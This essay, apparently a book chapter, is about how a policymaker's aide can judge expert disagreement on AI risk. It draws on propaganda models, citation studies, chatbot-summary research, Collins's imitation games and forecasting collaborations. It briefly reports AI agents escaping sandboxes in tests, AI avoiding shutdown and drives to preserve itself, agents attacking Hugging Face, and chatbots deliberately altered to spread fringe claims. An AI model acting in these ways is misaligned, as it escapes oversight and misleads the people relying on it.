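An advocate can mislead a legislator without telling her anything false. In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet highlighting research that suited the industry and questioning research that did not. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this tactic selective sharing in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, and they built a computer model to find out when it works.

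The scientists in the model compare two treatments. The old one succeeds half the time, and the new one is slightly better, though nobody knows that yet. Scientists who favour the new treatment keep testing it, share their results with colleagues, and revise their opinions according to the rules of probability. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They do no research, but they hear from some of the scientists and revise their opinions in the same way. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

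A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a new treatment succeeds 60 percent of the time, and scientists test it in 30 studies of ten patients each. By chance alone, about five of the studies (16.6 percent) will have four successes or fewer. About six more will have exactly five, and the other 19 will correctly show that the treatment works more often than not.

Suppose a policymaker thinks the true success rate is equally likely to be 60 percent or 40 percent. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. The five unlucky studies might contain 18 successes and 32 failures in total. That is 14 more failures than successes, so the net effect is to divide the odds by 1.5 fourteen times.

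| What she sees | Successes | Her odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The five unlucky studies | 18 of 50 | About 290 to 1 that the treatment is worse |
| Those five and seven typical studies | 60 of 120 | Even |
| All 30 studies | About 180 of 300 | Billions to 1 that the treatment is better |

Her reasoning is sound, and every study she read was honest. The only problem is how the studies reached her. The second row shows that she would need to read seven typical studies, with six successes each, to get back to where she started.

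Larger studies are much less likely to give the propagandist a misleading result to send. If the scientists had put the same 300 patients into three studies of 100, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that even one study pointed the wrong way. For the same reason, a company that pays for its own research and hides the results it dislikes does best to run many tiny studies. Weatherall and colleagues argue that selectively sharing other scientists' results is often a better tactic than funding research, because it costs less and is harder to detect.

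They also found that having more scientists in a field can make policymakers' beliefs less accurate if each policymaker still listens to the same number of them, because the propagandist has more results that are misleading by chance to choose from. A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist when such results are common. Policymakers who heard from more of the scientists were harder to fool.

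In another version, a well-meaning journalist replaces the propagandist and always reports one study on each side. The policymakers still move towards the truth, but they never do better than if the journalist had picked two studies at random, and they often move much more slowly. American broadcasters worked under a rule rather like this from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

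The model fits only part of the dispute about AI. It applies to tests of how AI systems behave, because their results vary, but not to human extinction, which researchers cannot study through repeated trials. A campaigner for the aide's bill could send her only the tests in which an agent broke out of its sandbox, and an AI company's lobbyist could send only those in which the agent stayed inside. The results would be genuine, but neither set would show her how often agents escape. She should ask each of them how many tests there were and how they chose the ones they sent. Either side can also select witnesses this way, by inviting only those who agree with Hinton or only those who agree with LeCun.

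Real policymakers are less trusting than the ones in the model, who never suspect that anyone has filtered what they see. The aide knows that lobbyists filter evidence, but it is hard to know how far to discount them. Weatherall and colleagues mention other work in which sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources left people permanently polarised. If she ignored the campaigner, she would not hear about some real escapes that the company had no reason to mention. Getting the full set of results from whoever ran the tests is safer than guessing how much to discount what each side says.

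### The few papers that governments cite

Government documents also cite research selectively, even without intent to mislead. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) examined 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization, cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. These organisations directly cited only 0.71 percent of the papers published since 2015.

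Policymakers also repeatedly cited the same people. Asatani and colleagues divided the papers into 23 fields and found that fewer than 5 percent of the cited authors accounted for 30 percent of the cited papers. In climate modelling, just 258 people, or 0.62 percent, accounted for that share of papers. In data science and AI, 3.5 percent of authors did, and the leading authors had no clear central group of collaborators. AI therefore looked more open than climate science, but the data stop in 2023 and miss most of what governments have written about AI since ChatGPT.

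This may be partly because officials cite people they know. For climate modelling, Asatani and colleagues matched 2,450 papers by the most-cited group with papers on nearly the same subjects by other scientists. Policy documents cited 50.1 percent of the first set and 28.1 percent of the second. Of the 258 leading authors, 97 had also helped to write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which advises governments. However, papers matched by subject may still differ in quality. The panel may have chosen these scientists because their work was better, and officials may have cited it for the same reason.

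Whatever the cause, a paper that cited no research already used in policy documents had a 0.25 percent chance of appearing in one, compared with 30 percent for a paper that cited more than eight such works. This pattern puts good arguments about AI from outside the usual sources at a disadvantage, especially those that exist only as forum posts, which officials may hesitate to cite.

The pattern is similar in physics. Lee and Yoon (2026), in *The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy*, linked policy documents from American and international bodies to the journals of the American Physical Society. They found 757 documents that cited 1,156 of the 435,253 papers in the collection. Officials preferred general and interdisciplinary physics to the specialised work that makes up most of the field. If they treat AI in the same way, a minister considering a bill on sandboxes is more likely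 to see a broad essay on AI and society than a technical paper on sandboxes.

Officials can cite a paper to support a decision they have already made, so a citation does not show that the paper changed anyone's mind. Lee and Yoon therefore looked at whether other policy documents later cited the ones that drew on physics. Citing interdisciplinary physics made no clear difference, but documents that cited geophysics had about 24 percent more influence by this measure, probably because climate change is a prominent political issue. This measure still only counts citations, so it is weak evidence of what any government did.

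Experts can also shape policy before anyone writes a document that cites evidence. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found that the early American agenda on AI was "primarily expert-driven" and that the public had little part in directing it. The term "expert-driven" doesn't specify which experts, and on AI risk, where experts disagree, that could decide the outcome.

The aide can at least avoid counting the same research several times. Asatani and colleagues found that papers by the most-cited group spread to 1.73 times as many organisations as other papers did, and that large bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank tended to cite new work before smaller ones did. So if she reads in three official reports that AI agents are becoming harder to control, she should compare the reports' footnotes, because all three may rely on the same paper.

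## Asking a chatbot what the experts think

The aide would need hours to compare the footnotes of three official reports, but a chatbot can summarise all three in a minute. She might also type "Do experts think AI could cause human extinction?" and copy the answer into her briefing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text.

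A language model draws on far more text than the aide could ever read, but only on text. On Collins and Evans's scale, it offers a large amount of primary source knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that specialists learn what to take seriously mostly by talking in small groups, and that no model takes part in those conversations. The physicists who declined to read Clapham's paper published nothing about it, so a model has nothing from them to learn from.

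Writing can also lag behind what specialists know. When the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser, was new, scientists who worked from circuit diagrams stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode. This mattered because it kept one wire short, but the explanation became widely known only later. Until then, a model trained on every published diagram would probably have given bad advice.

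This is much less of a problem once a question is settled. Collins and Thorne asked nearly twenty chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them correctly said no. The aide has difficulty because an answer about an unsettled question can read just as smoothly.

### Ten fringe papers

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested how much a fluent answer reveals about its sources. Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, physicists at Cardiff University, wrote questions on gravitational waves and on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure the constant, but no accepted theory predicts it.

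The team put the questions to an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, the model behind ChatGPT in late 2025, and to two altered versions, one for each topic. They had told the altered versions to rely on ten papers from viXra, a preprint server for work outside the mainstream. The two physicists then marked each answer out of ten for correctness.

| Question | Ordinary GPT-5.1 (two marks) | Altered version (two marks) |
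|---|---|---|
| **Fine-structure constant** | | |
| Can a deeper law of physics explain it? | 6, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Can a closed mathematical expression represent it? | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Can the Madelung constant, a number from the study of crystals, express it? | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Can anyone derive it from optimal packing? | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Is it related to the golden ratio? | 8, 9 | – |
| **Gravitational waves** | | |
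| Do they exist? | 7, 9 | 1, 0 |
| What are they? | 7, 9 | 0.5, 2 |
| Can anyone detect them? | 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| Has anyone detected them? | 7, 6 | 2, 1 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | 8, 7 | 2, 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |

The dash stands for two missing marks.

The ordinary model mostly reproduced mainstream physics. Its marks averaged 7.9 and never fell below 6, which is a good reason to trust a chatbot on basic questions with well-known answers. The first question in the table is different, because the correct answer is that nobody knows yet. GPT-5.1's answer included the claim that the constant probably follows from a deeper theory. One physicist gave that answer 10 and the other gave it 6, their widest disagreement. Questions about AI risk are more like this question than the other ten.

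Ordinary models also did badly when the question contained a mistake. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy pair.

The altered versions gave confident wrong answers, and none of their known marks was above 2. According to one answer, the fine-structure constant follows from a deeper law "across the literature", but the answer drew on only ten papers, all from viXra. It therefore misreported both the physics and how far experts agree, while citing authors and dates in the usual academic way. The errors on gravitational waves were harder to see, especially for someone who checked only the yes or no. The altered version correctly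 answered that the waves exist and that LIGO has detected them, but then denied that they are ripples in spacetime.

The physicists probably knew which version had produced each answer, though generous marking can't explain a gap this wide. A bigger limitation is that the team did not test whether the public would believe the altered versions. Their evidence is that the non-physicists on the team could not have detected the difference without help. They also see no reason to think that anyone would come across such a version at present, so the study is not evidence that ordinary chatbots promote fringe science. It does show that bad sources need not make a chatbot's writing less convincing.

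### When a summary claims more than the paper

Suppose the aide avoids bad sources by giving the chatbot a good paper to summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 such summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles.

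In the study, a summary counted as too broad if it made any of three changes that the original did not support: dropping the numbers and describing a whole category of people, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the time limit.

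Twenty of 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad claim of this kind. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries of those abstracts contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
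| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model they tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they could only guess why. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and their differences from the abstracts were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that the models' tendency to overgeneralize may come from scientists' own writing. People who rate answers during training may also prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable.

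For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the models with summaries that medical experts had written for doctors. They report that the machine summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, but most readers will take it for a ratio of frequencies. If 30 of every 100 human summaries were too broad, the odds would be 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 68 in 100 machine summaries, a little more than twice as many. The experts were also a demanding comparison, since press officers with something to promote might have done much worse.

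Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but advises readers to treat its conclusions with some skepticism. One reason to do so is that some of the changes it counts are harmless. If a trial found that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats, a summary saying that it "does not" would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader claims went beyond the text, not whether they were justified. That is a reasonable test of a summary, but it means that the totals combine serious errors with small changes of tense.

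The newest of the ten models in the study dates from early 2025, and no repeat with models released in 2026 has turned up, so these percentages may not hold for the chatbot the aide uses. Later models have done well on a related task. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models on papers about whether microbes cause cancer. They rated the strength of the evidence much as experts did, though GPT-5 was slightly stricter. GPT-5 found only one of the four errors that a human reader had spotted in how the papers presented their results, but it also found three that the reader had missed. This suggests that a chatbot can be a useful second reader when the aide wants to know how certain a finding is. The 2026 study did not test whether a chatbot can tell her how many experts agree with a paper or whether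 they take it seriously.

### Putting the question about AI risk

All this evidence comes from physics and medicine, but the most common change that Peters and Chin-Yee found could easily affect an answer about AI risk. Linguists call a sentence such as "AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction" a generic, because it describes a category without specifying how many members it covers. It could be based on the AI Impacts survey or on the views of a few famous people. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences and found that their interpretations differed. The aide should therefore ask the chatbot for the survey, the exact question and the number of replies, and then look them up.

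The wording of her own question may matter too. Survey medians depend heavily on the disaster and the date, so a small change in wording could change which median she gets. Collins and Thorne describe an opposite problem, "overshadowing", in which one answer is so common in the written record that a model repeats it even after someone has changed the question enough to make it nonsense. If the aide asked what security engineers think about extinction, she might get the familiar survey of AI researchers instead.

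She can check for the first problem by asking why most experts think AI will cause a catastrophe and then, in a new conversation, why most experts think such fears are exaggerated. If the chatbot explains both without questioning either premise, she has learned some arguments but still doesn't know what most experts think.

The company behind a chatbot also has an interest in the answer, although it is hard to say which answer would benefit it. It might gain customers if people thought AI was safe, but if LeCun is right about regulatory capture, it might also gain if legislators thought AI was dangerous. Collins and colleagues point out that developers already have to adjust their models to stop them from repeating racist and misogynistic text, and that someone could use the same power to promote an opinion, which they call "malignment". Their altered versions show that this is possible,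 but they are not evidence that any company has done it on AI risk.

Comparing chatbots from rival companies might reveal a slant in one of them. But the companies train their models on much of the same text, so the aide should treat agreement between chatbots like agreement between experts who make the same errors.

### Could a chatbot become an insider?

Collins thinks a chatbot's resemblance to a person with interactional expertise is misleading, even though it is fluent in the language of fields in which it has never worked. He and Thorne ask how well a model can mimic experts when it gets its data from text, leaving open whether models really understand anything. They expect the mimicry to fail where specialists' judgements have not yet been published, so experiments can address part of the dispute.

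Collins and Thorne concede that a model might pick up some of the physicists' preferences from text alone, because mainstream papers rarely discuss the sort of work that appears on viXra. They also expect that models will soon be able to learn from speech, and they imagine one listening to gravitational-wave physicists as Collins did. But Collins could not make most of the judgements that specialists made about Clapham's paper. He and Thorne think a model, like him, would lack the general training in physics that specialists get before joining the specialty.

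They also worry that a model trained on speech would learn from everybody's conversations, whereas a scientific community controls who takes part in its own. This is a good argument against collecting speech indiscriminately, but a weaker one against recording only specialists who agree to it.

In AI safety, however, much of the conversation is already public text, on forums such as LessWrong. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages between people who know one another face to face as a continuation of conversation. Many safety researchers do know one another, so some of their forum threads may be the kind of discussion that models supposedly cannot reach. The aide might be able to learn from a model trained on those threads which objections to instrumental convergence safety researchers are tired of hearing.

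This reply is convincing for the forums, but they would teach the model only one community's judgement. The model has far less text from which to learn why other researchers ignore the subject, and none where researchers haven't written down their results or doubts. Little has been written about a new argument in its first weeks, when the aide would most like to know whether to take it seriously. Collins and Thorne add that relying on what people already write about would exclude radical new ideas from the outset.

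A fair test would be to ask specialists from two communities which of several new preprints they would read, and to ask a chatbot to predict their answers. Older papers would be less useful. For example, the arXiv filter failed to flag Weber's 1996 paper, but a chatbot might now recognise it as one that physicists ignored, because Collins has published several accounts of this. The aide could try a small version of the test with the preprint she sends to specialists, as long as she writes down the chatbot's prediction before they reply.

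## What taking part in the research community teaches and distorts

Collins spent about ten years talking with gravitational-wave physicists over coffee, lunch and dinner, whereas a chatbot can only read what specialists have written. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) says that by the end he could discuss their work well, although he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He tested how well he could discuss it by having physicists try to tell him apart from one of their own.

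### Passing as a physicist

A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins, who is not a physicist, and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out Collins. Seven could not tell, which is the better evidence that his answers could pass for a physicist's. The other two chose him as the real physicist, but two people guessing at random would both do that one time in four, so their votes don't show that he did better than the physicist.

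The rules helped Collins. He and Evans explain that they banned mathematics and edited out obvious signs of style, and that nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006) said he had "fooled" the judges, but Collins insists that it was not a hoax and that he could answer because he understood the subject.

By 2015 he went to only about one of the physicists' meetings a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he took a more elaborate test. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, such as how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. Nine people answered them, and the markers scored the 72 answers in random order, from 1 for not knowing the physics to 4 for knowing it, so each person could score at most 32.

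| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | From two social scientists who knew Collins's work | From two other social scientists | From Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
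| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins nearly as many marks as they gave one another. They gave the social scientists almost as many as the astronomers and astrophysicists, although the best of the latter had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers on them for review committees. This counts against the Physics World reviewer, who would rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another specialty than by a fluent sociologist. But referees may have to check a calculation, which Collins could not do. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers later. One gave every group about the same score, but the other gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19, so at least one physicist from outside the field could tell Collins from the specialists.

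The third column of marks matters most to the aide. The two social scientists without special knowledge of the field gave every group between 17 and 20. If she is like them, a specialist's answer and a well-read amateur's will look about equally good to her. Two markers is a very small sample, but they could compare the answers side by side, which she will seldom be able to do.

Passing the test does not show that Collins could judge whether the physics was true. One question was why the designers of the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, wanted to put it underground. Collins thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, which slightly changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors. He marked the physicists down because he was sure they had this wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been the accepted one ten years earlier. Physicists had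 since decided that the air had little effect and that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem.

His answer would probably have earned full marks in 2005, although the wind and the ground were the same then as in 2015. The test measures whether someone says what specialists currently say. Learning to talk like specialists brings a newcomer closer to the truth when they are right, but it also passes on any mistakes they share.

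Collins could correct a technical error like this with a few emails or a short conversation. He found it much harder to replace what he had known about the people. He had saved 104 emails from 45 people, sent over two days in September 2015, just after the physicists picked up their first signal. He roughly knew 20 of the senders; a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message because he didn't know who was writing or why. When he told one physicist that he found an argument very weird, the physicist agreed but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. An outsider reading the same email could have judged it only by the argument.

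### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky is the best-documented case of an outsider joining the AI risk community. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. In 2007 he heard about the dangers of advanced AI from supporters of the Singularity Institute, the small research organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and now called MIRI.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute. It wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in reasonable harmony with what people want. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked such a design, switching it on would have a more than 90 percent chance of leading to disaster, because nobody could have tested the theory first.

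Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of program. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He called this kind of program a tool, and a program that carries out its own plans an agent. He saw no reason why a very intelligent AI couldn't be a tool. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or were mistakes the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

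These arguments relied on an inference that the aide might also make. Few people with relevant expertise supported the institute, so Karnofsky supposed that the experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. This would have been a good guess about Clapham's paper, but Karnofsky (2016) says in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that it was wrong about AI risk, because no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise". Most of these experts had not thought about the question.

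A longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives many reasons for the change. It doesn't sort them into arguments, events and contact with people, but most fit one of these categories.

| Kind of reason | What Karnofsky reports |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it harder to see how a system reaches its answers. The criticisms he saw of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did not persuade him. |
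| Events | *Superintelligence* got a much better reception than he expected. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. A conference on AI safety met in Puerto Rico. The institute became better run. |
| Contact with people | He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, without necessarily having concrete objections. He came to respect the reasoning of several effective altruists, and one of them was his housemate. |

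Karnofsky says Bostrom's book and the reaction to it influenced him most dramatically, and he calls his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor. But he learned about some of that reaction from people he knew. Friends in AI gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and he relied partly on reports from the conference. The open letter that followed the conference was too broad for him to take it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. A reader with only the book and the letter would have had much less reason to change her mind. This is a good argument for taking part, because Karnofsky learned what experts' silence meant by talking to people close to them.

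Karnofsky's new friends may also have made the idea seem more normal to him. His account is one person's description of his own change of mind, given afterwards, and people are often poor judges of which reasons moved them. In his favour, he mentions the housemate without being asked and admits that he isn't certain he was right to change his mind. He also noticed that no AI researcher seemed to be using his distinction between tools and agents against the book, and took this as a sign that the distinction mattered less than he had thought. Companies did later build agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face.

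Karnofsky mainly changed his opinion of the people who worried about AI and of whether money could help. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) had already published his opinion that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He also resolved to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists take seriously. That is reasonable if they have thought about a subject longer than anyone else, but it also makes him more likely to adopt any mistake that is popular among them.

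### Does learning the ideas make people worry?

In Field's survey, as in Karnofsky's case, greater familiarity was associated with greater concern. The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, and Field concludes that anyone who wants to communicate the risks should start by explaining those concepts.

How Field recruited respondents affects how far the results can be trusted. Most of the 1,090 people on the mailing list had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, to which Field also belonged. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers.

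Field's two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", are clusters of answers that tended to go together. For example, people who expected AIs to remain tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other, so many respondents probably held some opinions from each cluster.

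The abstract reports that 78 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while the results section gives 77. Since 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention even if other people exaggerate it.

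According to the abstract, only 21 percent had also heard of instrumental convergence, but in Field's own table 37 percent knew more about it than its name. The 21 percent figure must be a mistake or refer to some higher level of knowledge.

Even with correct figures, the survey can't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because worried people may be more likely to read about safety. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried before they have read anything. Then 60 percent of the worried ones and 5 percent of the others study the subject, and nobody changes their mind. Three quarters of those who know the concepts would be worried (120 of 160), compared with about a tenth of those who don't (80 of 840). A survey would find a strong link between knowledge and concern, although the reading made nobody more worried. Joining a research group could also produce this link, if new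 members pick up the vocabulary and the worry from the same colleagues.

Field's averages give a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much of the difference. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is part of what instrumental convergence predicts, safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. Although 70 percent of the academics knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, their average was close to the safety researchers' on the prediction itself. The groups differed much more on how much to worry, so teaching academics the term might not bring them much closer. This is only suggestive because the sample included about ten safety researchers.

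Another of Collins's imitation games suggests why the groups know such different things. Blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, because blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk. Similarly, safety researchers need the ordinary terms of machine learning for their work, but a machine-learning researcher can have a long career without hearing the terms safety researchers use. Most people who don't know those terms may therefore never have considered the arguments for AI risk. If so, their lack of concern is weak evidence against those arguments.

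### Eight weeks of argument

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by recruiting people who already disagree and having them talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, with 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All the concerned participants were specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

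For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of the cruxes would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times as large at the end. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention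 to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. The questions they examined that would have answers by 2030 did not explain most of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways, such as by avoiding shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

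Sceptics' low starting estimates are part of the reason the disagreement may persist. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the chance of an alarming test result at 10 percent. Even if she thinks a catastrophe could happen only after that result, seeing it should raise her estimate to no more than 1 percent (0.001 ÷ 0.10). To reach 20 percent, she would have to see something she had thought at most 0.5 percent likely (0.001 ÷ 0.20). She could therefore respond sensibly to everything that happens before 2030 and still be far from the other side's estimate.

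The main disagreements that remained included:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The two groups also started from different assumptions about history. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they thought sudden extinction was unlikely. Concerned participants noted that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones after arriving, and they were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. A few weeks of discussion gave neither side much reason to change its assumptions, since no experiment could show which comparison was right.

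The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts were closer over longer periods and for a wider range of harms. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will do severe harm and whether anyone will survive it.

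Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone with an opinion on AI risk. Their contact was also brief compared with Collins's ten years, and they didn't have to leave their own colleagues to take part. A sceptic who spent ten years at a safety organisation might well come to share its view, but it would be hard to tell whether she changed her mind because of the evidence or because of the people around her.

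### Friends, funders and careers

People who join a research community may already differ from everyone else. Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to enter the field. They therefore heard the case for worrying from one of its strongest advocates before they did any research. Insiders could fairly reply that every field attracts people who think its subject matters. But seismologists can check their early beliefs about earthquakes against instrument readings, and nothing comparable exists for correcting an estimate of extinction risk.

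Funding can make a field more uniform. Government agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who already worry about AI. In the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky says the organisation deliberately gave a few people's judgement great weight in its grants, and that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is support people and communities who deeply share the philanthropist's values and goals. He says his own change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. Karnofsky left in April 2024, according to the organisation, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

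In his defence, Karnofsky says that people who share his goals are especially useful as critics, and that he also values critics who reject those goals. The funder has acted on this to some extent by paying for a project in which half the participants were sceptics. None of this shows that the funder tells researchers what to conclude, but it may not need to if it mostly funds people who already agree with it about what matters.

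Personal ties are easier to document than their effects. Transformer traces some of these ties through METR, which began as part of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded that centre, had worked at OpenAI. He later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, whose models it evaluates.

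Insiders answer that the field was bound to be close-knit because a few people worked in it almost alone for close to a decade, and that people who trust one another share information faster. Transformer's sources generally thought that researchers handle these conflicts in good faith, and Transformer adds that academics often marry each other too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". That preference is understandable, but a field that grows this way will be slow to admit people who think differently.

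Career interests have given researchers reasons both to play down the risk and to play it up. A decade ago, Karnofsky heard that AI researchers were reluctant to discuss the risk because it might make them look unserious, so some may have been more worried than they let on. Now Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how models work, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Money is a poor explanation for most of these choices, since the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. But people also want their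 work to matter, and safety research matters less if the danger turns out to be small.

Researchers may also follow a few influential people. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. This is only his explanation, and his public criticism shows that prominent insiders do disagree. Better evidence comes from the adversarial collaboration, where one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is probably because participants expected their peers to change their minds only if they had learned something new. Deferring to peers is sensible if they examine the evidence themselves, but their agreement adds little if they are all waiting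 for one another, just as experts who share errors count as fewer experts.

### Can insiders speak for outsiders?

One remedy is to bring more outsiders into the research. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) argue in *Virtual diversity* that this is right as a matter of social justice but only sometimes improves the science. A community that is too uniform may fail to test its own assumptions, but misinformation and endless objections may prevent one that admits everybody from ever reaching a conclusion. Far more groups also have relevant experience than a field could include directly.

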